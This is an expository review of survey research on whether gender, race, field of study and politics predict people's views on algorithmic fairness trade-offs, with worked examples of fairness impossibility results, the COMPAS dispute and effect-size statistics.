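# Does Demographic Background Predict Attitudes Toward Fairness Trade-offs in Algorithmic Decisions? The Survey Evidence and Its Limits

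## Fairness criteria, why they conflict, and what it means for a trait to predict an attitude

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated predictions about people treat different groups, such as men and women or Black and white defendants. Most of these predictions estimate risk, such as the chance that a loan applicant will fail to repay or that a defendant will commit another crime. A person or a second program then uses the estimate to make a decision. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria, which are conditions a decision procedure must meet to count as fair, and have proved that several of the most natural ones cannot all be met at once. Whoever builds or buys the algorithm therefore has to choose which criteria to give up, and people disagree about that choice.

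Since about 2017, researchers have run surveys on whether gender, race, education, politics or personal experience predicts which side people take in fairness trade-offs. The interest comes largely from a mismatch between the people who build algorithms and the people subject to them. Pierson (2017), in *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, points out that computer science is demographically very skewed. The population that court algorithms sort is also skewed. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, cite figures for 2014 in which Black Americans made up 13.2% of US residents and 37% of prisoners. If views on fairness differ by demographic group, the builders may settle these trade-offs differently than the public would, which is one argument for recruiting builders who resemble the public.

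### The criteria in one example

Suppose an algorithm flags defendants it predicts will reoffend, and a court applies it to two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 people reoffend, and the algorithm flags 50 people, 30 of whom reoffend. In group B, 20 people reoffend, and the algorithm flags 20 people, 12 of whom reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend (base rate) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
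| People with a flag | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Correct flags | 30 | 12 |
| Mistaken flags | 20 | 8 |
| Reoffenders without a flag | 20 | 8 |
| Non-reoffenders without a flag | 30 | 72 |
| Accuracy: correct predictions out of all predictions | 60 of 100 (60%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |
| Predictive value: correct flags out of all flags | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| True positive rate: reoffenders with a flag | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
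| False positive rate: non-reoffenders with a flag | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A judge can rely on a flag equally in either group, because 60% of the people flagged in each group reoffend. The algorithm also flags 60% of reoffenders in each group. But it mistakenly flags 40% of the people in group A who would not reoffend, compared with 10% in group B.

Accuracy and predictive value are easy to confuse, and writers often use "accuracy" for both. Here the groups have identical predictive values, but their accuracies differ by 24 points, mainly because group B contains many people who are easy to classify as low-risk. Respondents may therefore interpret a survey question that mentions only "accuracy" in different ways.

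Three more terms recur in the surveys. Equal outcomes, which statisticians call statistical or demographic parity, means that the algorithm flags the same share of each group. The algorithm in the table above fails this criterion because it flags 50% of one group and 20% of the other. Equal treatment means applying the same rule to everyone, without using group membership as an input. An algorithm can satisfy equal treatment and still produce the results in the table, because age, address or number of past arrests may differ between the groups. Equal impact means adjusting the procedure so that its errors or outcomes are similar across groups.

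### Why the criteria conflict

The false positive rates in the table are not a sign of careless programming. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they follow from the other numbers. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the predictive value, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The formula follows from counting flags. The number of correct flags is the number of reoffenders times TPR. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones, so a predictive value of 60% means two mistaken flags for every three correct ones. The false positive rate is the number of mistaken flags divided by the number of non-reoffenders, and the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders is p/(1 − p). The false positive rate is therefore 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 40% for group A and 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 10%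 for group B.

If two groups have different base rates and a flag has the same predictive value in both, the groups cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates. Chouldechova lists the options, and each has a drawback. One could keep the predictive value at 60% and lower group A's false positive rate to 10%, but the algorithm would then catch only 15% of the reoffenders in group A. One could instead equalise both error rates and let the predictive values differ. If group B's false positive rate rose to 40% while the algorithm still caught 60% of its reoffenders, a flag in group B would be right only 27% of the time. The last option is to accept unequal false positive rates, as in the table.

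Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three conditions for scores that run from 0 to 1. The first, calibration within groups, requires that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 in each group reoffend. The other two require that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. All three can hold only if the algorithm predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

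*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a short version of the core argument. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p. That average also combines the average score of reoffenders, m₁, with the average score of non-reoffenders, m₀, so p = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. If m₁ and m₀ are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's shows that the gap in base rates equals itself multiplied by (m₁ − m₀). Unless the gap is zero, m₁ − m₀ must be 1, so every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

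Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the three conditions can be approximately satisfied only in cases close to one of the two exceptions. This holds however the scores are produced, whether by a computer or a panel of human judges. Matsui Smola and Smola trace the problem to work from the 1960s and 1970s on educational and employment tests. They prove that when base rates are unequal, no informative but imperfect score can satisfy any two of three broad notions of fairness: equal distributions of scores, equal error rates, and scores that mean the same thing in each group.

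These proofs treat base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, instead let people change their behavior in response to the penalty for being flagged. An authority could then choose penalties that bring both groups to the same rate of offending, which would remove the conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive values. But this might require a heavier penalty for one group than for the other for the same flag, which many people would call unfair.

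Making decisions fairer can also make them less accurate. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that scores ten applicants from a regular group and ten from a protected group. With one cut-off for everyone, the bank approves 83% of the reliable borrowers in the regular group but 60% of those in the protected group, and 70% of its predictions are right. If it lowers the cut-off for everyone, it approves 80% of the reliable borrowers in the protected group, but accuracy falls to 55%. If it lowers the cut-off only for the protected group, accuracy falls only to 65%, but the bank no longer treats the two groups equally. In much of the survey research, people are asked to choose between options of this kind.

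### The COMPAS dispute

Most survey scenarios borrow from the real case of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to score, from 1 to 10, the risk that a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published the figures that started the argument over its fairness in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical companion to a 2016 article. Its reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was rearrested within two years. They counted any score above 4 as higher risk. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

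In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the tool's maker, rejected the charge of racial bias, arguing that its scores had similar predictive value for Black and white defendants. By ProPublica's own count, a higher-risk score was right for 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received one. Flores and colleagues, who had no stake in the product, also found similar rates for both groups at each level of the scale. Police rearrested 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants in the low-risk category, and 73% and 75% in the high-risk category.

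Both sides had their numbers broadly right. The rate of new arrests was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants, so under Chouldechova's formula the two groups could not be equal on both measures at once. In the newsroom's counts, the false positive rate was 1.9 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. By the formula, the difference in base rates alone would have made it about 1.6 times as high, even with equal predictive values and equal true positive rates.

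Some objections concerned the data. Flores and colleagues objected that the reporters had tested the scores on people awaiting trial, although the scales were designed for people under supervision after conviction, and that they had grouped medium risk with high. ProPublica had also run the analysis with the high category alone, and the disparity grew to three to one. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies an error in the dataset's construction that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects predictive values but barely changes the false positive rates. A more serious concern is that the data record arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova notes that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI's latest figures at the time, so if the chance of getting caught differs by race, the base rates themselves are misleading.

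Survey designers borrowed the Broward County figures as well as the story. In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) showed participants a bail algorithm with false positive rates of 45% and 24%, close to the real ones, and compared it with alternatives whose equalised rates they had to invent. They avoided the term "false positive" and described a defendant whom the algorithm mistakenly denies bail. The scenario is realistic, but it ties fairness to crime, race and the American courts, so the answers may generalise poorly to decisions about loans or school places.

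### What it means for a trait to predict an attitude

A trait predicts an attitude if knowing the trait improves a guess about the person's answer. The improvement can be large or tiny, and researchers report it in several ways.

The simplest measure of how well a trait predicts an attitude is the difference between two groups' averages. In one of Pierson's surveys, respondents rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether a program that recommends courses to students should use gender, even if women would then see fewer science courses. Men averaged 3.0 and women 2.5, a gap of half a point. Another measure is the odds ratio. In the same survey, 41% of men and 29% of women answered 4 or above. The odds of that answer were 41 to 59 for men and 29 to 71 for women, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.7. Men were only 1.4 times as likely as women to answer that way, which is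 the ratio of the percentages. To know the size of the gap from an odds ratio, one must also know how common the answer is, since a ratio of 1.7 can separate 41% from 29%, or 1.7% from 1%.

Surveys use different scales, so researchers compare gaps between groups by dividing the difference in averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread within each group. The result is called the standardised difference, or Cohen's d. If women average 0.3 standard deviations higher than men, and the answers in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen woman has a 58% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen man, where 50% would mean no difference. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, give the formula for this chance as the normal distribution function at d/√2. The two curves overlap by about 88%.

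Another way to express the same gap is the share of variation that the trait explains. For groups of equal size, the correlation between gender and answer is r = d/√(d² + 4). *Meaningful Associations Redux* (Dick, Comer and colleagues, 2025) also describes this conversion. Here r is 0.148 and r² is 0.022, so gender explains about 2% of the variation in answers. The other 98% is variation within each gender.

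The same gap can still matter in a vote. If half of the men fell above the line that separates support from opposition, about 62% of the women would. A trait that barely helps to guess one person's opinion can therefore decide which option wins a majority in a group. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls benchmarks such as "small" for 0.2 and "medium" for 0.5 arbitrary. A comparison with other research is more useful. Dick and colleagues cite a review of social psychology in which the median standardised difference was 0.36, so a gap of 0.3 would be ordinary. The conversions can also mislead. In simulations by Perugini and colleagues, the probability and overlap measures were inaccurate when answers were lopsided or one group's spread was much larger, and answers on a seven-point scale often bunch at one end.

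The size of a gap is a separate matter from how sure one can be that it exists. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when no true difference exists. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists, and Lakens gives 0.80 as the usual minimum. With 30 people in each group, the power to detect a gap of 0.5 is only 0.48, according to Dick and colleagues. Detecting a gap of 0.3 with a power of 0.80 takes about 175 people in each group. Failing to find a gap in a small survey is therefore weak evidence that none exists. If a small survey does find a significant gap, the estimate is probably too large, because only unusually large estimates reach significance in small samples. In a survey of ten thousand people, even differences too small to matter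 will be statistically significant.

Interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another, are harder to detect. An example is a racial gap in attitudes that appears for only one kind of algorithm. In the COMPAS data, high-risk white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-risk white defendants, while the figure for Black defendants was 2.99. ProPublica concluded that the score worked differently for the two groups, although the result just missed the 5% threshold for statistical significance. Flores and colleagues objected that the threshold should be far stricter with more than 10,000 people, and that the size of the difference deserved more attention than its significance.

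None of these statistics shows that a trait causes an attitude. Suppose women are more often Democrats than men are, and Democrats more often favour equal impact. Gender would then predict support for equal impact even if it had no influence apart from party. Researchers try to separate gender from party by comparing women and men of the same party, which is called controlling for party. But this can also remove some of gender's own influence, since experiences that differ by gender may partly explain why people choose a party. The plain gap between women and men is enough to judge whether a mostly male team is likely to hold different views from the public, but judging whether a computer science course changes students' views requires evidence of cause.

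### Samples and conjoint experiments

A gap measured in one set of respondents may not exist in another. In a probability sample, each member of the population has a known chance of selection, which lets researchers estimate how far the result may be from the true figure for the whole population. A convenience sample consists of whoever was easy to reach. Harrison and colleagues hired 502 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and did not claim that they represented any larger public. A quota sample falls between the two, because a company recruits respondents until they match the population on a few traits. Mourali and colleagues recruited 1,975 American adults this way, matched on age, gender and ethnicity, though they could not fill every quota, including the one for Asian women over 58. Even with this matching, people who join an online panel may differ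 from other adults in education, trust in technology or interest in politics.

The same study used a conjoint experiment, as did several of the other surveys. Respondents choose between two options, and a computer randomly varies several attributes of the choice: how accurate each algorithm is, which group it disadvantages and by how much, and how severe the consequences are. Each person in the study by Mourali and colleagues made 12 choices, for 23,700 in all, enough for a power of 0.88 to detect an attribute that shifts the choice by 2.5 percentage points. Because the attributes are randomized, a difference in choices between a small and a large loss of accuracy is an effect of that loss. Respondents' gender, race and party are not randomly assigned, so gaps between groups in the same experiment show only that these traits predict choices, not that they cause them.

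## The first surveys to report a gender gap: social media users, the public and computer science students

Emma Pierson, then a computer science researcher at Stanford University, ran some of the first surveys on whether men and women settle fairness trade-offs differently. She presented two surveys at a conference in 2017 and released them that December as *Gender differences in beliefs about algorithmic fairness*. In March 2018 she extended the study by surveying students in two computer science classes before and after a lecture on the subject.

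### The questions and the respondents

Pierson wrote four opinion questions, which respondents answered on a scale from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for stronger agreement. For the course question, respondents rated whether an education company's algorithm for recommending classes should use a student's gender if this made the recommendations more accurate but meant that women saw fewer science classes. For the race question, they rated whether an algorithm that predicts crime should reduce racial disparities even if this makes it less accurate. The other two questions were whether courts should use algorithms instead of human judges, and whether companies may keep the details of criminal justice algorithms secret. Only the course and race questions are fairness trade-offs, because someone could prefer human judges or dislike secrecy whatever they think about fairness between groups.

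Pierson recruited people for the first survey through social media and academic email lists. Her analysis covered 91 men and 72 women. Of these, 49 were from computer science, 37 from other sciences or mathematics, and 77 from the humanities. Only 6% of respondents, or about ten people, were Black or Hispanic, so she did not compare racial groups. People who hear of a survey through academic contacts are probably more educated than most and more interested in the topic.

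To reach a broader group, Pierson used Google Consumer Surveys, which showed short questions to people trying to read an article on a news site or similar page. She analysed answers from 291 men and 282 women. She asked them only the course question because she doubted that people would understand the race question in so little space. A white paper by Google (2018) gives the limit as 175 characters per question. The class surveys covered 87 students, 22 of them women.

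The table shows the average answers. A high number means a preference for accuracy on the course question but for smaller disparities on the race question.

| Survey | Course question: men | Course question: women | Race question: men | Race question: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media (163 people) | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| General public (573 people) | 3.0 | 2.5 | not asked | not asked |
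| Students before the lecture (87 people) | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Students after the lecture | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

In every row, men gave more weight to accuracy than women did. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if men and women really had the same average, was 0.00003 for the course question in the social media survey and 0.0004 for the race question. Working back from these p-values gives gaps of about 0.67 and 0.57 standard deviations, well above the median effect of 0.36 in social psychology.

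On the course question, men and women both averaged far below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so both groups mostly opposed the use of gender, women more firmly. On the race question, women in the social media survey leaned towards reducing disparities, while men were close to the midpoint.

Men and women did not differ significantly on the remaining two questions in that survey. On secrecy, both averaged 2.4. If opinions varied about as much as they did on the other questions, the true gap is unlikely to be much more than half a point in either direction. The result on human judges is less clear. Men averaged 4.2 and women 3.7 (p = 0.056, just above the usual threshold for significance). That gap is about 0.3 standard deviations, and a survey of this size would detect a gap that large only about half the time.

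Pierson also found no significant association between field of study and any of the answers, but the survey was too small to rule one out. A comparison of 49 computer scientists with 77 people from the humanities has a 78% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, but it would miss a difference of 0.3 standard deviations nearly two times in three. The class surveys add little evidence, because only three of the students came from the humanities, and a comparison with so few people would miss even a difference of a full standard deviation more than half the time. Women made up 29% of the computer scientists and 52% of the humanities group, but this did not explain the gender gaps, which remained significant when Pierson controlled for field.

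### Why the gap was smaller among the public

Among the public, the gap on the course question was 0.5 points, less than half the gap in the social media survey. An answer of 4 or above, which includes the neutral midpoint of 4, came from 41% of men and 29% of women. The odds ratio is 1.7, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 2.4, so the true gap could be slight or considerable. Most people of both genders, 59% of men and 71% of women, were against using gender.

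Pierson suggested that the gap shrank because some people hurried through the question or misunderstood it. Careless answers do not depend on gender, so they pull the two averages together. Santoso, Stein and Stevenson offer some support for this in *Survey Experiments with Google Consumer Surveys*. When they repeated several well-known experiments on the platform, the effects were in the usual direction but mildly weaker, by an amount that varied with the complexity of the question.

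Errors in recording gender could have had the same effect. In surveys on websites, Google guessed respondents' gender from the sites they visited, and according to its help page *Inferred demographics*, a shared computer can lead to a wrong guess. Pew Research Center (2012) checked the guesses by asking respondents their gender. Of those Google had labelled as men, 79% said they were men, and so did 28% of those it had labelled as women. If Pierson relied on guesses of this quality, the measured gap would be 51% of the true one (0.79 − 0.28 = 0.51). A measured gap of 0.5 points would then correspond to a true gap of about 1 point, close to the gap in the social media survey.

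The guesses may have been better than that by 2017. *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings* (Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues, 2018) compared Google's guesses with what about 500 online workers reported about themselves in 2014. For people logged in to a Google account, the guess used for advertising across the web was right for 74% and wrong for 8%, and Google made no guess for the rest. With this error rate, Pierson's true gap would be about 0.6 points. Both corrections assume that people with the wrong label think like others of their own gender. But a woman whom Google takes for a man because of her reading habits may also have opinions closer to the average man's, in which case the wrong labels would hide less of the gap.

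One gender gap in Pew's comparison was smaller on Google's platform than in the telephone survey. By telephone, 59% of men and 43% of women preferred a smaller government with fewer services, a gap of 16 points. On Google's platform, which guessed respondents' gender, the figures were 62% and 51%, a gap of 11 points.

The second sample was broader than the first, but it was not a probability sample. Pew compared results for 48 questions with those of its own telephone surveys and found a median difference of 3 percentage points, although several differences were between 10 and 21 points. Such errors matter less for estimating a gender gap than for estimating overall support, because an error that affects men and women equally leaves the gap unchanged.

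### Views before and after a lecture

At the end of the 2017 version, Pierson considered whether men and women might come to agree if they could debate and reflect. She doubted it, since experts in algorithmic fairness and moral philosophy still disagree after long reflection. In a first test of the idea, the class surveys asked students the same questions before and after an hour-long lecture on algorithmic fairness, which Pierson gave.

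On the course question, the average rose from 2.1 to 2.5 among men and from 1.4 to 1.6 among women, so both groups became slightly more willing to use gender to improve accuracy. The class average rose by about a third of a point. On the race question, the men's average stayed at 4.4 and the women's fell from 5.3 to 5.0, which hardly changed the class average.

The spread of students' answers did not consistently narrow afterward, as it would have if the lecture had produced a consensus. The gender gap grew from 0.7 to 0.9 points on the course question but fell from 0.9 to 0.6 on the race question.

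Pierson had no control group of students who answered twice without hearing the lecture, so it is hard to know how much of the change was due to the lecture. Some students may have changed their answers because they had thought about the questions since the first survey. Others may have moved towards what they took to be the lecturer's opinion, particularly as she had also written the questions.

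Pierson argues that disagreements about algorithmic fairness may stem from fundamental aspects of people's background or life experience. A gap that persists after an hour's lecture is only weak evidence for this. With 22 women in the sample, the surveys could not measure changes in the gap precisely. If answers within each gender have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a student's two answers correlate at 0.6, the margin of error on the change in the gap is about 0.7 points in either direction. A lecture that halved the race gap could therefore have produced the same results as one that left it unchanged. The scale also limited how much opposition women could express. Their average on the course question was 1.4, so more than half of them must have answered 1 and could not record stronger opposition.

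Even a precise result would not show where the gap comes from. A lecture gives men and women the same information, and if this shifts their average answers equally, the gap stays the same, whether it comes from years of experience or from a first impression of the question. Discussion between men and women over several weeks would be a better test, especially if some classes, chosen at random, answered both surveys before their discussions began.

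### Fifteen comparisons, six significant gaps

Across all the surveys, Pierson compared men and women 15 times and found six significant gaps: two in the social media survey, one among the public and three among the students. When a researcher runs many tests, some will probably look significant by luck. Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, gives the standard formula. If no true differences exist and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in k tests with a threshold of α is

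1 − (1 − α)^k

If there were no real gaps and the tests were independent, 15 tests with a threshold of 0.05 would have a 54% chance of producing at least one significant result, so a single significant gap would have been very weak evidence. Six gaps were significant, and under these assumptions six or more would occur in about one study in 19,000. The tests were not independent, because the same people answered several questions and the students answered them twice. This makes clusters of false positives more common, but chance alone is still an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern.

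Which gaps remain statistically significant depends on the correction for multiple tests. *Distal outcomes in mixture modeling* (Carter, 2026) describes three common corrections. The strictest of these, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/15 = 0.0033. Both gaps in the social media survey easily meet this threshold. In the public survey, comparing 41% with 29% gives a p-value of about 0.003, but the percentages are rounded, so the exact value could be above or below the threshold. The students' gaps probably don't meet it. With 22 women and 65 men, a gap of 0.9 points would meet it only if the standard deviation within each gender were below about 1.2 points, and in the social media survey it was at least 1.7.

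The Holm correction starts from the same threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it a little for each one after that. The threshold for the third smallest is 0.0038, so the public survey has a slightly better chance of passing. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results that a researcher declares significant, which leaves some risk that one or two are wrong. The public survey passes this test easily. All six gaps would pass if the largest of their p-values were 0.02 or less.

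Rubin argues that researchers often apply such corrections when they do not need them. His example is a study of gender differences in attitudes towards biology, chemistry and physics. Researchers need a correction if they would claim "a gender difference in attitudes to science" after a significant result in any one subject, because they have three chances to be wrong. They do not need one if they draw a separate conclusion about biology from the biology test, because they then have only one chance to be wrong, however many other subjects are in the survey. By this reasoning, Pierson's general claim that gender predicts beliefs about algorithmic fairness needs a correction, and the result remains significant after one, but a claim about the course question alone does not need one.

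The public survey largely avoids the problem of multiple tests, because by then Pierson had settled on one question, knew which direction the gap should take, and ran one main test on new people. The survey also meets the definition in Nosek and Errington (2020). *What is replication?* calls a study a replication if either outcome would count as evidence about the earlier claim, and here a gap would make the claim more credible and no gap would make it less so. One could object that the absence of a gap might not have been counted against the claim, since Pierson could have blamed hurried respondents, as Pierson did for the smaller gap. Nosek and Errington warn that people who already know a result can dismiss a failed replication in this way, so they want researchers to commit in advance to taking either outcome seriously.

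Follow-up tests of this kind can easily fail. In their first 289 responses, Tschantz and colleagues found that several habits and traits, including using an ad blocker, were significantly associated with the accuracy of Google's guesses. None of these associations was significant in the remaining 192 responses. Pierson's gap on the course question reappeared in a sample more than three times the size of the first, but the race question never had a comparable test. The students' answers point in the same direction, but they come from a small group in a narrow setting.

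### What the course question measures

The best-supported gap therefore comes from a question in which women are the group that loses, so it is unclear whether women care more than men about fairness between groups in general or about what happens to women in particular. The distinction matters for Pierson's argument that algorithm designers should be more representative of the public, because a general difference in values would affect far more decisions than a concern for one's own group.

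The course question also combines two objections that fairness researchers distinguish. A supporter of equal treatment would object to the algorithm using gender at all, while a supporter of equal impact would object to women getting fewer science recommendations. Both would answer 1, although they would disagree about an algorithm that used gender to recommend more science classes to women. A respondent might also doubt that a recommendation is "accurate" if it only reflects which classes women have taken in the past.

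On the race question in the social media survey, women still gave more weight to reducing disparities than men did, by about one point. Because that question does not mention women, the result is some evidence that they were not only looking after their own group. Politics could explain the gap instead. Pierson asked about gender, field of study and race, but not party, so she could not check whether the women in her samples were further to the left than the men. Later surveys have not always found a gender gap, and *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) points to political views and personal experience as the traits that matter in bail decisions.

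Asking about the opposite case, where using gender helps women, would distinguish between some of these explanations. The scenario could come from an experiment in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021). Participants estimated how well people had done on a math test, with help from an algorithm. When the algorithm ignored gender, participants rated women below men on average, although the women had done better. When it took gender into account, the difference disappeared.

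Suppose a survey asked men and women whether that algorithm should use gender. If women answered the course question out of concern for women, they should now favor using gender more than men do. If women object more than men to any use of gender, they should still be more opposed. If men simply care more about accuracy, they should favor using gender at least as much as women do, because here the more accurate algorithm also treats women better.

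## Students, developers and AI practitioners: does field of study or technical training matter?

Pierson found no link between field of study and views on fairness, but her samples were too small to rule one out. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, compared people who build AI with the American public. They surveyed a sample of 743 adults that matched the US census on gender, age, race, region and income. They also surveyed 175 AI practitioners and 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data for training AI. If anything, practitioners put fairness ahead of accuracy, even though earlier research had identified performance as the central value in machine learning.

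### Practitioners and the public

The researchers excluded anyone who failed more than one of four comprehension checks, which left 516 people from the public, 607 crowdworkers and 140 practitioners. The public sample lost 31% of its members, so it may no longer have matched the census. The practitioner sample is even less representative. Of the 175 practitioners originally surveyed, 156 answered an open call on Twitter and 19 came through mailing lists at a large technology company. People who volunteer for a survey about values in AI probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do.

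Respondents first picked the five most important values for AI from a list of 12. The public chose safety most often, at 76%, and more than 60% also chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked fairness, inclusiveness and dignity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often.

Respondents then rated the importance of seven of the values for particular systems, such as one that a bank uses to screen loan applicants. Practitioners rated fairness slightly lower than the public did, by about 0.23 standard deviations after controls for demographic traits. This is compatible with their choices in the first task, because they rated most of the other values lower too. Women rated all seven values higher than men did. Their ratings were about 0.2 standard deviations higher for both fairness and performance, so they give no reason to expect a gender gap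 when the two conflict.

The last task asked respondents to choose between conflicting values. In one version of the fairness question, developers realise that making a system "treat all people equally" may make its predictions less accurate, and respondents say which goal the developers should put first. The public split almost evenly. The table shows differences from a regression that holds the other traits constant. They are measured in residual standard deviations, which describe the spread in answers that the regression doesn't explain. The figure for politics assumes that the researchers scored political leaning from 0 to 1.

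| Comparison | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners and the public | Practitioners 0.13 closer to fairness | No |
| Crowdworkers and the public | Crowdworkers 0.22 closer to performance | Yes |
| Women and men | Women 0.08 closer to performance | No |
| Black and white respondents | Black respondents 0.16 closer to fairness | No |
| Liberals and conservatives | Liberals 0.32 closer to fairness | Yes |
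| A medical clinic and a bank | Answers about the clinic 0.54 closer to performance | Yes |

The margin of error on the practitioners' figure is about 0.2 in either direction, so they may not differ from the public once other traits are equal. Of the practitioners, 52% called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and Jakesch and colleagues calculate that this explains about 27% of the raw difference in how the two groups evaluated fairness. Familiarity with machine learning made almost no difference to the answers. However, the regression already separates practitioners from everyone else, so this result mainly compares more and less knowledgeable people within each sample.

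The gender result conflicts with the result from Pierson's race question, on which women leaned more towards reducing disparities than men did. Here the estimated gender difference is close to zero and in the opposite direction. With 1,246 people in the regression, it is unlikely that women lean towards fairness by more than about 0.05 relative to men. Controlling for politics cannot have masked a large gap, because women in these samples were no more liberal than men. The wording might explain the conflict, since Pierson asked about racial disparities in crime prediction, while this question doesn't mention any group.

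It is also unclear what respondents thought they were choosing. The survey described a fair system both as one that treats everyone equally and as one that works equally well for everyone, which covers both equal treatment and equal impact. It did not say how much accuracy would be lost. Practitioners might have had a particular fairness criterion in mind, while other people endorsed fairness as an ideal. We cannot tell from the survey whether this happened. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) points out that it gave little information about how people reasoned.

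The results for crowdworkers are contradictory. In the regression, they lean more towards performance than the public does, but the paper's text describes them as less likely to prioritise it. Until someone resolves this, we can't use the survey to judge whether crowdworkers can stand in for the public on this question.

### Computing students and law students

Surveys of students come closer to testing the effect of a field, because most students have not yet started a career in it. For *I agree with the decision, but they didn't deserve this*, Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues surveyed 99 students in computer science and related subjects between September 2019 and May 2020. The students read about a car insurer that sets prices from personal details and driving behaviour, and an airline that used age, gender and family circumstances to decide which passenger to move off an overbooked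 flight. In a third scenario, two people who differ only in race and repayment rate each ask for a $50,000 loan, but the lender has only $50,000. The students judged three ways to divide the money: equal shares, shares in proportion to repayment rates, or everything to one person.

For each decision, students rated six statements from 1 to 5, including whether they agreed with it, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome. Agreeing with a decision did not always mean approving of it in other respects. In the insurance scenario, 37% agreed with the decision, but 50% thought the driver did not deserve it. In the loan scenario, students judged a proportional split the most just and giving all the money to one person the least just.

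None of the answers differed significantly by gender, previous training in algorithmic fairness or self-rated knowledge of it. But 61% of the students were men, and with a sample of this size and make-up, a gender gap of half a standard deviation would be statistically significant only about two times in three. The questions also differ from the trade-offs in Pierson's surveys. In the loan scenario, students choose between two ideas of a fair share, with no mention of lost accuracy or error rates across groups.

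Kasinidou and colleagues found five differences between undergraduates and postgraduates. For example, undergraduates were more opposed to giving the whole loan to one person. The evidence for these differences is weak because the study allowed so many comparisons. For each of five decisions, students responded to six statements and a question about whether the information was sufficient. That makes 35 possible comparisons, of which one or two would be expected to reach significance by chance. The smallest p-value was 0.013, and none of the five differences would remain significant after the corrections for multiple tests that Pierson's main results passed. *Perception of fairness in algorithmic decisions* (Kleanthous, Kasinidou and colleagues, 2022) reports the same differences, but it analyses the same 99 students, so it is not a replication.

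Kleanthous and Kasinidou (2025), in *Legal Affiliates’ Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making*, later put the same scenarios to 150 law students and young lawyers. This group judged the equal split of the loan the most just, whereas the computing students had preferred the proportional one. Kleanthous and Kasinidou suggest that knowledge and training in a field strongly shape views on fairness, but the two samples differed in many other ways.

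| | Computing students | Law students and young lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 99 | 150 |
| Recruitment | Through colleagues and social media | Paid, through the survey platform Prolific |
| Gender | 61% men | 69% women |
| Location or nationality | 86% studying in the UK or elsewhere in Europe | 44% South African, 18% British |
| Most just way to divide the loan | In proportion to repayment rates | Equally |

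Race could account for much of the disagreement over the loan. The law sample was 45% Black and 45% white, and Black respondents were more favourable to the equal split on all six statements. They gave the fairness of the process a median rating of 5, compared with 3 among white respondents. The sample's racial make-up may therefore have affected which split was rated highest. Many of the Black respondents were probably South African, so the difference may also reflect nationality. A fairer comparison would use law and computing students from the same universities and test the difference between them, which Kleanthous and Kasinidou did not do.

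The law study found four significant differences between undergraduates and postgraduates, but they concerned the airline and the equal split of the loan. Law undergraduates and postgraduates did not differ on the decisions where their computing counterparts had. If extra years of study had a general effect on judgements of fairness, one would expect at least some of the same differences in both samples.

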